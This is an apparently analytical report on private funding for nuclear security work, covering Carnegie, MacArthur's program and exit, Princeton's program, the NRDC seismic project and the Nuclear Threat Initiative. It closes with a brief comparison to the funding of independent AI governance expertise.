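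Before the 1991 coup, Carnegie had a team that understood the Soviet arsenal and that some senators already knew. That was enough to produce a plan in one autumn, but the popular version, in which the plan was finished beforehand, is not quite right. Hamburg called the Harvard study "quick and dirty" and said that it took a couple of months after the coup to map where the weapons were. Carter, Perry and Steinbruner's fuller statement of cooperative security came out in 1992, after the law had passed.

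Carnegie had also begun the program to prevent a different crisis, a war between two stable superpowers, and its own experts did not expect one of them to disappear. At a meeting in 1988, Hamburg told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, then worried that he had been carried away. Nunn thought Hamburg might be a little optimistic about the timing. This is a good argument for supporting people and institutions broadly, because a project grant in 1983 for guarding the weapons of a collapsing Soviet Union would have looked strange, and probably nobody would have applied for one.

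The argument has a selection problem, though. Nunn-Lugar is famous because a crisis came that suited the experts Carnegie had funded. Little gets written about study groups whose crisis never came or whose senators lost their seats. Without a count of those failures, a funder can't tell whether Hamburg's approach works one time in three or one time in fifty. The 1991 bill was also easy to pass in some respects. It took a small amount from an existing defense budget, and its sponsors could get around the main obstacle, public dislike of foreign aid, by calling the program defense.

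### What Carnegie funds now

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes the foundation as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, with more than 620 grants worth about $180 million since 1983. That averages a little over $4 million a year, and the total is less than half of what Congress provided in the first Nunn-Lugar law.

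The January 2026 round went to 20 organizations, in grants of $300,000 to $800,000. Even if Carnegie paid for the whole round, that would be only about 4 percent of its grant budget for the year. Princeton received the most, for technical research on arms control, and Harvard received $600,000 for work on deterrence and nonproliferation. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 for a program to connect specialists in nuclear policy with specialists in artificial intelligence.

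Eight of the 20 grants, worth about $3 million, came through a group of funders that Carnegie organized in 2025. According to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), the group began with $10.2 million to spend over two years, and its other backers were Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The Global Challenges Foundation has since joined. Of these eight grants, the one most like the work of 1991 pays New America, a Washington think tank, $400,000 to develop options for stopping a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off.

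None of the 20 grants mentions Congress in its stated purpose. Carnegie may pay for contact with Congress elsewhere, but these grants fund the analysis without the seminars and dinners that gave Carter his audience.

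## The MacArthur Foundation's forty years in nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago funder built on an insurance fortune, started a program on international peace and security in 1984, a year after the Carnegie Corporation revived its nuclear grants. MacArthur stayed in the field when Ford and others left, and from 2016 it was the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons. For thirty years it supported many kinds of people without requiring them to meet a particular target. Then it put about $100 million toward one measurable goal. Five years later, evaluators could not see how the grants would lead to that goal, and MacArthur decided to leave the field.

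### Paying for rude questions

Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led the program's creation largely out of personal conviction, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. He recruited Ruth Adams as its first director. Adams was not a scientist, but she had twice edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Peace advocate Ruth Salzman Adams dies at 81*, she was the only woman at the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed the nuclear danger.

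Wiesner's worry resembled Bundy and Doty's a decade earlier. Benedict, Platz and Schlater recall in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that many young Americans had avoided studying security after the Vietnam War. The people who remained in the field thought mostly about deterrence, the doctrine that a threat of retaliation prevents attack. Wiesner expected graduate students to ask established scholars "rude questions".

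Ford had responded to this problem by funding a few leading universities. MacArthur funded them too, but it also supported scholars elsewhere with fellowships through the Social Science Research Council, and it gave research and writing grants to journalists, activists and independent analysts. In her seven years as director, Adams helped distribute $133 million to 655 recipients, ranging from Harvard and Cornell to Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. She also encouraged work in sociology, anthropology and literature. The board and its advisers spent the first year debating whether to focus on nuclear weapons or also cover the causes of war more generally. They settled on a flexible program, which suited Adams, who thought poverty made people insecure just as weapons did.

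Some of the results would have been hard to plan. In the late 1980s MacArthur paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship and test whether their instruments could detect a nuclear warhead on one of its cruise missiles. John Holdren, a board member who later became President Obama's science adviser, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip. MacArthur also supported physicists who combined research with activism. Cornell's experts on missile defense helped organize a national boycott of research for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the 20 leading American departments had pledged not to work on it. It is unclear how much the boycott depended on MacArthur, since most signers had no grant from it.

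Much of the money went to the same institutions year after year. The MacArthur Foundation lists eight grants to the *Bulletin* between 1993 and 2008, worth about $4.9 million in total, and four of them were wholly or partly for general operations. The two organizations also shared leaders. Adams came to MacArthur from the *Bulletin*, and Kennette Benedict, who succeeded her as director in 1991, left in 2005 and ran the *Bulletin* for ten years. So the program officer, whose judgment settles most grants, came from the group that was applying for them. This need not mean favoritism, because a field this small has few people qualified for such jobs.

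MacArthur's account of these years is too generous to MacArthur in places. Benedict says that it gave Harvard's center some of its first funding in 1984, but Ford had committed $7 million to the center by 1977. She also says that MacArthur-supported experts laid the basis for the Nunn-Lugar program when they began discussing cooperative security with the two senators at a gathering around 1992, but Congress had already passed the Nunn-Lugar law in 1991. She credits the program with deactivating more than 28,000 strategic warheads in Russia, which exceeds the roughly 27,000 weapons in the whole Soviet arsenal in 1991. Lugar's own count was about 7,600. Her figure may include every warhead Russia retired, with or without American help. MacArthur did contribute, through its $5 million grant to the Brookings Institution and its support for the seminars where members of Congress met the experts.

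MacArthur's total for the whole period depends on what counts as nuclear work. When the foundation announced its new strategy, it counted more than 1,700 grants worth over $443 million, including grants on security in Asia. A later summary gives $460 million for the three decades before the new strategy began. By 2023 the foundation was citing nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million since 1984, somewhat less than the sum of the $460 million and its later spending. Even the lowest figure is more than twice Carnegie's count of $180 million since 1983.

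### The bet on weapons material

Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and inherited 18 programs. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that by the time she left in 2019, the foundation was closing 13 areas of work. It moved the money into four "big bets", time-limited programs with transformative goals, on climate, criminal justice, Nigeria and nuclear weapons. The nuclear program was the smallest, and the board endorsed it in December 2015.

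The program's guiding question, which Stasch posed in the MacArthur Foundation's announcement, *Nuclear Challenges*, was how to "end the world's reliance on weapons-usable nuclear material" while still meeting the demand for carbon-free energy. That material is highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and every nuclear weapon requires one or the other. Governments had cut the world's warheads from about 70,000 to under 16,000 but had not cut the material to match. Nearly 2,000 tons remained, enough to build tens of thousands of additional weapons. If countries stopped making the material and disposed of their stocks, nuclear powers could not rebuild their old arsenals, and other countries would find it much harder to build their own.

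The theory of change went roughly as follows:

1. Grantees develop policies, arrange talks between rival countries and train people for the field.
2. Officials learn more about nuclear dangers, and governments keep talking to each other.
3. By 2025 the nuclear regime is strong and stable. The regime is the set of treaties, laws and habits through which countries limit the spread of weapons, reduce existing arsenals and share civilian nuclear technology.
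4. By 2030 governments negotiate an agreement to stop producing the material and eliminate their stocks.

MacArthur also paid for work on the material in particular countries, such as Japan and South Korea, hoping that success there would make a global agreement more likely.

A think tank can do the first step and has a fair chance at the second, but the third and fourth depend on presidents. The gamble may have looked reasonable in 2015, because a series of summits under President Obama had led many countries to reduce or give up their material. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, pointed out to Inside Philanthropy that governments had been working on the problem since the 1960s. He thought it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five or ten years.

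Donald Trump's election in 2016 removed the conditions the plan depended on. In September 2017 the board endorsed a shift of money toward protecting existing treaties but kept the same goals. The strategy's first deadline, 2025, was based on the assumption that a president elected in 2020 would support the regime and need a full term to repair it.

### What the evaluators found

MacArthur hired ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy, in late 2017 to follow the program. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) covers 228 grants worth $100.8 million, which MacArthur made to 88 organizations between October 2014 and June 2020. That is more than $1 million per organization, compared with about $200,000 for each of Adams's recipients. Adams's annual spending was about twice the big bet's after inflation, though it covered more subjects.

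Between May 2019 and June 2020 the evaluators interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and analyzed what members of Congress had said and done about nuclear weapons. They had no comparison group, so they cross-checked their sources and looked for plausible contributions. For the congressional scorecard they hired Foreign Policy for America, which does its own political work on foreign policy.

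They sorted progress into three kinds. Palliative gains slow a decline, stabilizing gains maintain the status quo, and transformative gains improve on it. Most of the progress they found on treaties and diplomacy was palliative. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, grantees worked with European governments to preserve it, partly by seeking ways for Iran to trade despite American sanctions. One grantee said that a slow death for the agreement was better than a quick one. Other grantees kept up unofficial talks with Russians when official contact had largely stopped, including one held at the request of someone at US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal.

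The evidence from Congress shows how hard it is to attribute results to MacArthur's grants. MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work there, nine in each chamber, and placed them with both parties. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate. But offices that want a nuclear fellow probably already care about the subject, and ORS Impact concedes that it is unclear whether these members would have acted anyway. Less than 1 percent of what members of Congress said in public was about nuclear matters. The number who regularly discussed them online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of the 27 opposed the positions MacArthur favored.

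Grantees did better on the material itself, when a government already had a decision to make. ORS Impact links their work to four cases:

- the closure of an unfinished plant in South Carolina that would have turned plutonium into reactor fuel;
- American research money for running submarines on uranium that is unsuitable for weapons;
- workable proposals for Japan's surplus plutonium;
- long-term storage in Finland.

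These national policies are the best evidence that the money did more than produce papers, but nobody could explain how they would lead to a global agreement. The proposed treaty to end production had stalled at the United Nations, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could revive it.

They concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless the world changed and MacArthur revised its theory and its grants. They saw no line of sight to the 2030 agreement either. They found that neither the number of weapons nor the number of countries that had them had increased, but could not connect this to the grants. They judged the regime "considerably weaker" than when the program began.

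In its summary of the findings, the MacArthur Foundation warns that the evaluation covered one strategy and its deadlines, not the nuclear field or the grantees' work in general, and calls any broader use of the findings "a misuse of this report". The warning is correct, because the evaluators showed that a five-year program would miss a ten-year goal, and that is little evidence of whether the grants were worth making.

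### The decision to leave

In February 2021 MacArthur published the findings and emailed its grantees that the program would end. Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, gave the missing line of sight as the reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. MacArthur also says, correctly, that big bets are time-limited by design, but the foundation's evaluation of its final grants notes that the nuclear program ended earlier than planned.

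ORS Impact had not recommended that MacArthur leave the field. It listed opportunities for further work, such as supporting the Nonproliferation Treaty and setting rules for new kinds of reactor, and suggested ways to fix the theory of change. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board did not choose goals it had some chance of reaching. MacArthur could have done this fairly easily, since it had worked without a target for most of its time in the field.

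The program had also lost its supporters inside the foundation. Stasch left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear work for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco foundation that makes grants on nuclear weapons. The new president, John Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation has to end programs in order to "change with the times" and fund a more diverse set of grantees. This looks much like what happened at Ford after Bundy left. MacArthur's evaluation gave it a better-documented reason to stop than Ford had, but a new president might well have ended the program without one, since few people at the foundation still championed it.

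The evaluators had doubted that the United States and Russia would renew New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, but the two countries extended it in the same month that MacArthur wrote to its grantees. Pessimism about the wider goal still proved right. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, as the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* reported.

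So MacArthur was right that it would miss its target, but whether it was right to leave could not be determined from the evaluation. If the grants mainly slowed a decline, they were arguably more useful in 2022 than in 2015. But the money, about $15 million a year, might have done more good in one of MacArthur's other programs, and ORS Impact did not compare the programs.

### Thirty million dollars to say goodbye

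MacArthur gave its grantees about three years' notice and a final round of grants that it called the capstone. The MacArthur Foundation counts 52 grants worth roughly $30 million between 2021 and 2024. Nearly $26 million of this went to four "pillars", and ORS Impact rated each of them in November 2024:

| Pillar | Purpose | Money | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring in new people and organizations | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
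| Innovate | Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a climate measure | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Give flexible support to anchor organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The possible ratings, from worst to best, were "no progress," "some," "mixed" and "good," so "mixed" is the second-best. The evaluators based the ratings mainly on 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half of the interviews were with grantees, and the rest were with outside experts and other funders.

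The first three pillars started new work in a field that was about to lose its largest funder. Cultivate grantees designed or ran 63 policies to make their workplaces more diverse, and some of the people they brought in found jobs in the field. But a few grantees observed that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. The scholars working on alternatives to deterrence had about two years, too little for much serious research, and American policy was moving toward a nuclear buildup. The Lead grantees learned a lot about how nuclear energy advocates think, though many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power.

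Preserve got the best rating, but its goal was for organizations to be "taking steps" to raise money. All ten anchor organizations had done so by the time of the evaluation, but just under half had found any replacement funding. Most worried about keeping up their usual work, and a couple thought that they or the field were in a crisis. Good progress is a fair rating for that goal, but these results are much less reassuring about whether the organizations will survive.

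Three years of flexible money was probably the kindest exit MacArthur could afford. An endowment, which Ford had tried at Cornell, would have cost far more. At a five percent payout, permanently replacing $15 million a year would take a $300 million endowment, more than half of what MacArthur had spent on nuclear security since 1984. If MacArthur had turned the Preserve money into endowments, the ten anchors would have received an average of $64,000 a year each.

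The evaluators also applied the Strong Field Framework, Bridgespan's five-part test, to nuclear security. After forty years of MacArthur funding, and fifty years after Ford's first grants to university centers, the field met only one of the five criteria. It had a vast knowledge base but lacked a shared identity, since the older organizations concentrated on arms control and disarmament while newer ones worked on climate or diversity. The same people had led it for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. It had not organized the public behind its policies, and its funding was about to shrink. Adams's program had been designed to bring in the newcomers the field was missing, so either the effect wore off or the field failed to keep them.

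### How large the gap was

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the funding gap left by MacArthur's exit, only about $5 million a year from 2024. Others have said that the exit roughly halved philanthropic funding for nuclear security. The two claims use similar totals for the field but different assumptions about MacArthur's share and about who would replace it.

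Alexandra Toma, who led the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, used its data to estimate the effect of losing MacArthur's grants. Private donors were giving about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, and MacArthur had averaged about $15 million of that, roughly a third, from 2014 to 2020. Longview Philanthropy, a newcomer that advises donors concerned about catastrophic risks, expected to give around $10 million a year. Subtracting that from the loss left a gap of $5 million and a field with about $42 million, a cut of 11 percent.

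The claim that the field's funding halved is based on MacArthur's share at its peak and leaves out Longview. According to one of its grantees, MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 percent of the field's philanthropic money. Inside Philanthropy puts the big bet at around $20 million a year. If both figures are right, the field's total was about $44 million a year, close to Toma's figure. Even on these numbers, $10 million a year from Longview would cut the net loss to about $10 million, a little under a quarter of the total.

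The true figure is uncertain, because the data come from funders' own reports and leave out anonymous donors. Toma's estimate also relied on a plan rather than on money already given. She noted other possible sources of support, and praised the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed five months later, for understanding that political giving gets results. The donor group that Carnegie organized in 2025, with Longview as one of its backers, began with only about $5 million a year in total, though Longview may also have made separate grants.

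The net figure also does not show which organizations lost funding. Toma showed that MacArthur supported a number of organizations with few other large funders, and a new donor with different interests may not fund the same ones. She could therefore estimate a small gap and still predict, with "very high confidence", a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. She had a stake in the prediction, since her group exists to attract donors to the field and she was using the report to argue for more money. But the mechanism is plausible, because a new grant on artificial intelligence and nuclear command does not help a specialist on Russian plutonium whose job has disappeared.

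### The field after MacArthur

Grantees' descriptions of the loss vary with their finances. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters about it with "considerable urgency" in 2021, according to *'A big blow'*. By early 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that his organization was very stable and would "adjust accordingly". The letter sought supporters' help and the interview may have been meant to reassure them, so the truth probably lies between the two. Rachel Bronson, head of the *Bulletin*, said that the exit "will prove and is proving disruptive", though she noted more interest from readers under 35. Belcher, who is now among those affected, called it a setback and said that it showed how few funders the field had.

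The capstone interviews behind these accounts ended in July 2024, and some of the last grants were still running that November, so few organizations had yet gone a full year without MacArthur's money. But the evaluators reported that the field already had fewer resources.

Some support remained. The Skoll Foundation, which funds Ploughshares and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in early 2024 that it had no plans to change its work on nuclear weapons. Ploughshares offered to bring groups together and give them flexible funding. Palfrey suggested that MacArthur would stay involved in peace and security in some form, but without the old program.

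After MacArthur's exit, the Carnegie Corporation was, by its own description, the field's largest philanthropic funder. In January 2026 it awarded a round of $8.2 million, part of which went to Harvard, whose Managing the Atom project was one of MacArthur's ten anchors. That round was smaller than the roughly $10 million a year MacArthur gave while it was leaving the field, though Carnegie may make other nuclear grants during the year.

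## Paying scientists to work on arms control

In 2022 MacArthur gave Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security $1 million from its final funding for the nuclear security field. The program trains physicists who can check a government's claims about nuclear weapons without working for that government. Few other institutions employ such experts.

Many of the physicists who know the subject best work at weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Livermore in the U.S. Secrecy rules limit what they can say in public, and their employers have a stake in arms control policy. Christopher Paine, who worked on a nuclear test ban as a congressional aide, recalled in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that officials in both superpowers' weapons complexes saw disarmament as a threat to their existence. University physicists can speak more freely, but their departments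 hire and promote people for physics, so a young physicist who spends three years on treaty verification may not have a job afterward.

Outsiders also had to persuade people to take them seriously. Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group known for suing the government. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he says he knew nobody would listen to an environmentalist on nuclear weapons. So he and a colleague used Ford Foundation money to write a reference book on everything publicly known about the American arsenal. Bundy, who had left Ford by then, praised it in the New York Times Book Review, and more funding followed.

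### Princeton's outside analysts

Frank von Hippel, a particle physicist, and Harold Feiveson, who had worked on the Nonproliferation Treaty at the State Department, started the Princeton program in 1974. According to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Harold A. Feiveson*, the program began under another name, inside an environmental center in the engineering school. It moved to the school of public affairs in 2001 and has never been part of the physics department.

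The founders first worked on plutonium, which India used that year in its first nuclear test and which the American government wanted to use as reactor fuel. Von Hippel wrote in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995) that he had spent the 20 years before 1993 as an outsider without a security clearance. He worked with the executive branch only once in that time, when he provided analysis to help the Carter White House defend its decision to cancel a plutonium reactor.

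The MacArthur Foundation's *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs* lists about $15 million in grants for the program and closely related work between 2001 and 2022, or roughly $700,000 a year. One grant, for $1.8 million over four years from 2013, paid for two-year postdoctoral posts, fellowships for doctoral students in science and engineering, a seminar series, and part of the salaries of the people who trained them. Another $150,000 went to *Science & Global Security*, a peer-reviewed journal that the program's founders started with a Soviet colleague in 1989. The journal matters because scientists need publications to get hired, and papers on dismantling warheads don't fit most physics journals.

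Sébastien Philippe, a French researcher in the program, shows what this training can produce. He used a declassified archive to make the first independent reconstruction of how French nuclear tests in the Pacific had exposed the local population to radiation. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025), he says the resulting book led France to open its archives on the tests and improve compensation for victims. The article also credits the program with helping to end nuclear testing by the superpowers, a claim that is much harder to check.

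MacArthur's stated goal was a "small, but highly qualified, international group" of experts, so counting trainees would not help a funder much in judging the program. The program has so far continued after MacArthur's exit. Princeton received the largest grant in the Carnegie Corporation's January 2026 round, and The Daily Princetonian (2026) reported on one of the program's seminars that April.

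### Listening for explosions in Kazakhstan

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to catch cheating. American opponents of a full ban argued that the Soviets could weaken a test's signal by a factor of 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Soviet leaders distrusted the American demand for many inspections a year on their territory.

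Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify the halt. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, signed an agreement within a week. In 1987 Cochran said Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea, but in 2026 he said Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on July 9, and by the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometers from the Soviet test site.

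An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward almost instantly, while rock slipping along a fault in an earthquake usually takes longer. A small explosion puts more of its energy into rapid vibrations than an earthquake does, so seismologists look for explosions at higher frequencies than they normally use for earthquakes. They put the project's permanent instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 meters deep, away from surface noise.

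In September 1987 the Soviets set off three chemical charges of 10 or 20 tons near the test site. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand happened to arrive about a minute before those from one of the charges, and the seismologists could easily tell the two apart, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, said the charges produced signals comparable to those of a one-kiloton nuclear test in a cavern, and that instruments could detect them from well beyond 1,000 kilometers. But a 10-ton charge matches a one-kiloton bomb only if the cavern weakens the bomb's signal about a hundredfold. At the opponents' factor of 300, the signal would be more like that of a 3-ton charge, so anyone who believed that figure could still object.

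Estimating the size of a test is harder, because the earth absorbs part of the signal. The upper mantle under Nevada absorbs more than the mantle under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, an April 1987 talk, Cochran argued that American officials had not properly corrected for this when they accused Moscow of breaking a 150-kiloton limit on tests. The stations in Kazakhstan could help measure the absorption by recording American tests, whose size Washington knew.

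When the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, they made the scientists switch off the stations' instruments around each test, and the stations were down about half the time in the first two months. Cochran answered that the project was meant to show that nobody could test in secret, so it did not need to record tests that the Soviets announced. His argument was reasonable, and the shutdowns gave outsiders their first official notice of Soviet tests. But a network that the host can switch off cannot verify a treaty, so an agreement would have needed stronger rules.

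### Who paid, and what it changed

The American side of the project used only private money. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) names MacArthur, Carnegie, the Ploughshares Fund, three smaller foundations and an anonymous donor as the project's main funders. Cochran said in 1987 that NRDC had raised about $1 million in three weeks. In 2026 he remembered leaving a single meeting with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, but the earlier figure is probably more reliable. By the autumn of 1987 the project cost $2.4 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. MacArthur and Carnegie could probably fund the project so quickly because their staff already knew the subject.

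The project affected Congress before it produced much data. Paine was working for Representative Edward Markey, who wanted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Paine set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members crossed on their way to vote, and in August 1986 the House passed the measure. He says even supporters of a test ban had given it no chance. His account makes his own display look important, and there were other causes. The Soviets had not tested for a year, and a mass movement had been demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons since the early 1980s. But he also says American officials had insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union because they expected Moscow to refuse. A private group had now shown that Moscow would accept them.

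The administration would not let Soviet seismologists work at the Nevada stations unless they first attended a demonstration of its preferred method, which measures a bomb's shock wave with a cable in a nearby hole. The Soviets refused, and the Americans installed the permanent Nevada equipment without them. But in September 1987 the administration agreed to talks in stages, with an end to all testing as the final goal. Physics Today wrote that the project might have contributed to this, "for better or worse".

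Cochran told the Los Angeles Times that by that autumn officials opposed to a ban had also stopped claiming that verification was impossible, and now argued that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. The seismologists had largely answered the verification objection, but it was probably never the main one.

Congress stopped American testing only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The 1996 treaty banning all tests still needs nine ratifications, including the American one, to take effect. But every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The paper gives the participants' own judgments, and the end of the Cold War probably did more to end testing than any seismic station.

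Two later results are easier to trace. Paine, by then a Senate aide, drafted legislation that moved the stations to Air Force funding, so the project met Reich's test for a successful foundation experiment, which is that the state takes it over. NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, later held workshops with Soviet weapons scientists. At one in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff proposed to Viktor Mikhailov that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Paine says many people knew the uranium could be diluted, and that Neff's contribution was to work out how to sell it without upsetting the market.

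The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons uranium between 1993 and 2013, which participants estimate came from about 20,000 warheads. The scientists also introduced Mikhailov to senators on that visit, so they had some part in Nunn-Lugar, which is usually credited to Carnegie's grantees.

### The pledge against missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system in space that would shoot down Soviet missiles. Many physicists made both a technical objection, that it would not work, and a mostly political one, that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, wrote to Soviet scientists that the existing treaty limiting missile defenses should be stronger.

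Physicists at Cornell, some of them supported by MacArthur, organized the boycott of the program with colleagues at the University of Illinois. By 1987, most of the faculty in the 20 leading physics departments and in 120 other physics and engineering departments had signed the pledge.

The pledge showed how many physicists opposed the program, and it carried some weight because the signers were giving up research money. But other physicists could not check it as they could check a calculation of how many decoys would defeat an interceptor. It also gave the program's supporters a reason to dismiss the critics' calculations as politics, and it left the research to people who had not signed. The program continued. The program's former chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, reported "very impressive" tests of interceptors in the same 1987 journal issue that printed Cochran's talk.

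Some scientists worried about this kind of association. One of the seismologists who went to Kazakhstan told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he had no "political ax to grind" and wanted to distance himself from any political leanings NRDC might have. He still took part, and his public statement probably made his measurements more useful to NRDC.

### Posts that universities promised to keep

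Most of the physicists who signed the pledge did their policy work on the side. In 2002 MacArthur tried to make such work part of a professor's regular job by offering universities money for faculty posts in which people trained in the physical or biological sciences would teach and do research on security policy. MacArthur would pay for each post and related activities for an initial period if the university agreed to keep paying for it afterwards. Princeton received $1.35 million that year for work of this kind, and so did Stanford, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*.

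At a five percent payout, an endowment that pays a $150,000 salary costs $3 million, so the offer looked like a bargain. But many universities used the money for posts that already existed, which let them keep their promise at no extra cost and in effect freed their own money for other purposes. MacArthur could have prevented some of this by asking for a list of existing posts before it paid.

Cornell did create a new post, shared between its Peace Studies Program and its department of science and technology studies, although it had never made the annual payments it promised Ford in 1978. The provost's support helped, and a university is also less likely to overlook a professor than a budget item. That protection may last only until the professor leaves, when the university can give the post to another subject.

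MacArthur does not appear to have published an evaluation of the initiative or a count of the posts that still exist. Its later grants suggest that universities did not take over the whole cost of this work. In 2005 and 2006 it gave Princeton and Stanford more than $2 million each for research and training in science and security, and in 2013 it was still paying part of the salaries of Princeton's researchers and faculty. In 2021, as it was leaving the field, it gave Stanford a $1 million endowment for one nuclear policy fellow every two years. At an annual payout of five percent, the endowment provides about $100,000 per fellow. This is a much smaller commitment, but it does not depend on the university's budget.

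### Technical independence in AI

AI governance has a similar problem, and in some ways a worse one. Most people with the technical training to judge an advanced AI system work for the companies that develop them. Public AI institutes and nonprofits recruit from the same pool but usually cannot match the companies' pay. Fellowships that place technologists in government help with recruitment, but the fellows need somewhere to work afterwards.

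Von Hippel's generation could work at universities, which paid physicists' salaries whether or not foundations were interested in nuclear weapons, so foundations often had to pay only for a few years of training, some equipment and part of a salary. A physicist who stayed out of the weapons laboratories probably gave up much less income than an AI researcher who stays out of industry today. Donors to AI safety and governance may therefore have to pay more for each independent expert, and for longer. University posts like MacArthur's could still help if donors made sure that the posts were new and paid enough for people to stay.

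Independent experts also need access. Seismic waves cross borders, so a Norwegian station could record a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan in 1979 without Soviet cooperation. NRDC's scientists did need that cooperation for their stations in Kazakhstan, and they lost it whenever the Soviet military tested a bomb. Similarly, outsiders can test an AI model that a company has released, but they need the company's cooperation to examine its training data or a model still in development.

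## The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its single donor

Sam Nunn, the former senator behind the 1991 law on securing Soviet weapons, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2001 with one donor, whereas the seismic stations in Kazakhstan had seven main funders. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised NTI $250 million over five years (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched*, 2001). That was $50 million a year, slightly more than all private donors together were giving to nuclear issues two decades later, although NTI also worked on biological and chemical weapons.

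According to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*, Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, began a feasibility study in July 2000 and launched NTI about six months later.

### A pledge made in shares

Turner held most of his wealth in the media company AOL Time Warner, and he made his pledge in its stock. By October 2002 the shares had fallen nearly 80 percent, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002), and NTI was short of cash. A fall of that size turns $250 million of stock into about $50 million. NTI had spent about $37 million since its launch, or roughly $21 million a year.

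AccessWDUN reported that Turner would still fulfill the pledge, even while his environmental foundation dismissed two-thirds of its staff. By June 2008 he had paid roughly $70 million, or 28 percent of the pledge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ted Turner's plans include goading other donors to join his campaign* (2008).

Whether Turner broke his promise depends on what he promised. The Chronicle described the pledge as "up to" $250 million, while the Belfer Center's announcement gave a budget of $50 million a year. If he had promised a block of shares, $70 million was more than the block was worth after the crash, though he probably made some of his early payments when the share price was higher.

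The fall in the same stock did much less harm to Turner's other pledge, the $1 billion he promised to United Nations causes in 1997. In 2002 the shares were worth about as much as when he made that pledge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Support Extends Life of United Nations Fund*. By then he had paid half the pledge, and he spread the rest over another ten years. NTI was less lucky because Turner made his pledge to it much closer to the stock's peak. He sold nearly all his stock in 2003 for about $3 billion, and Fortune (2026) estimates that the stake had been worth around $11 billion in 1999.

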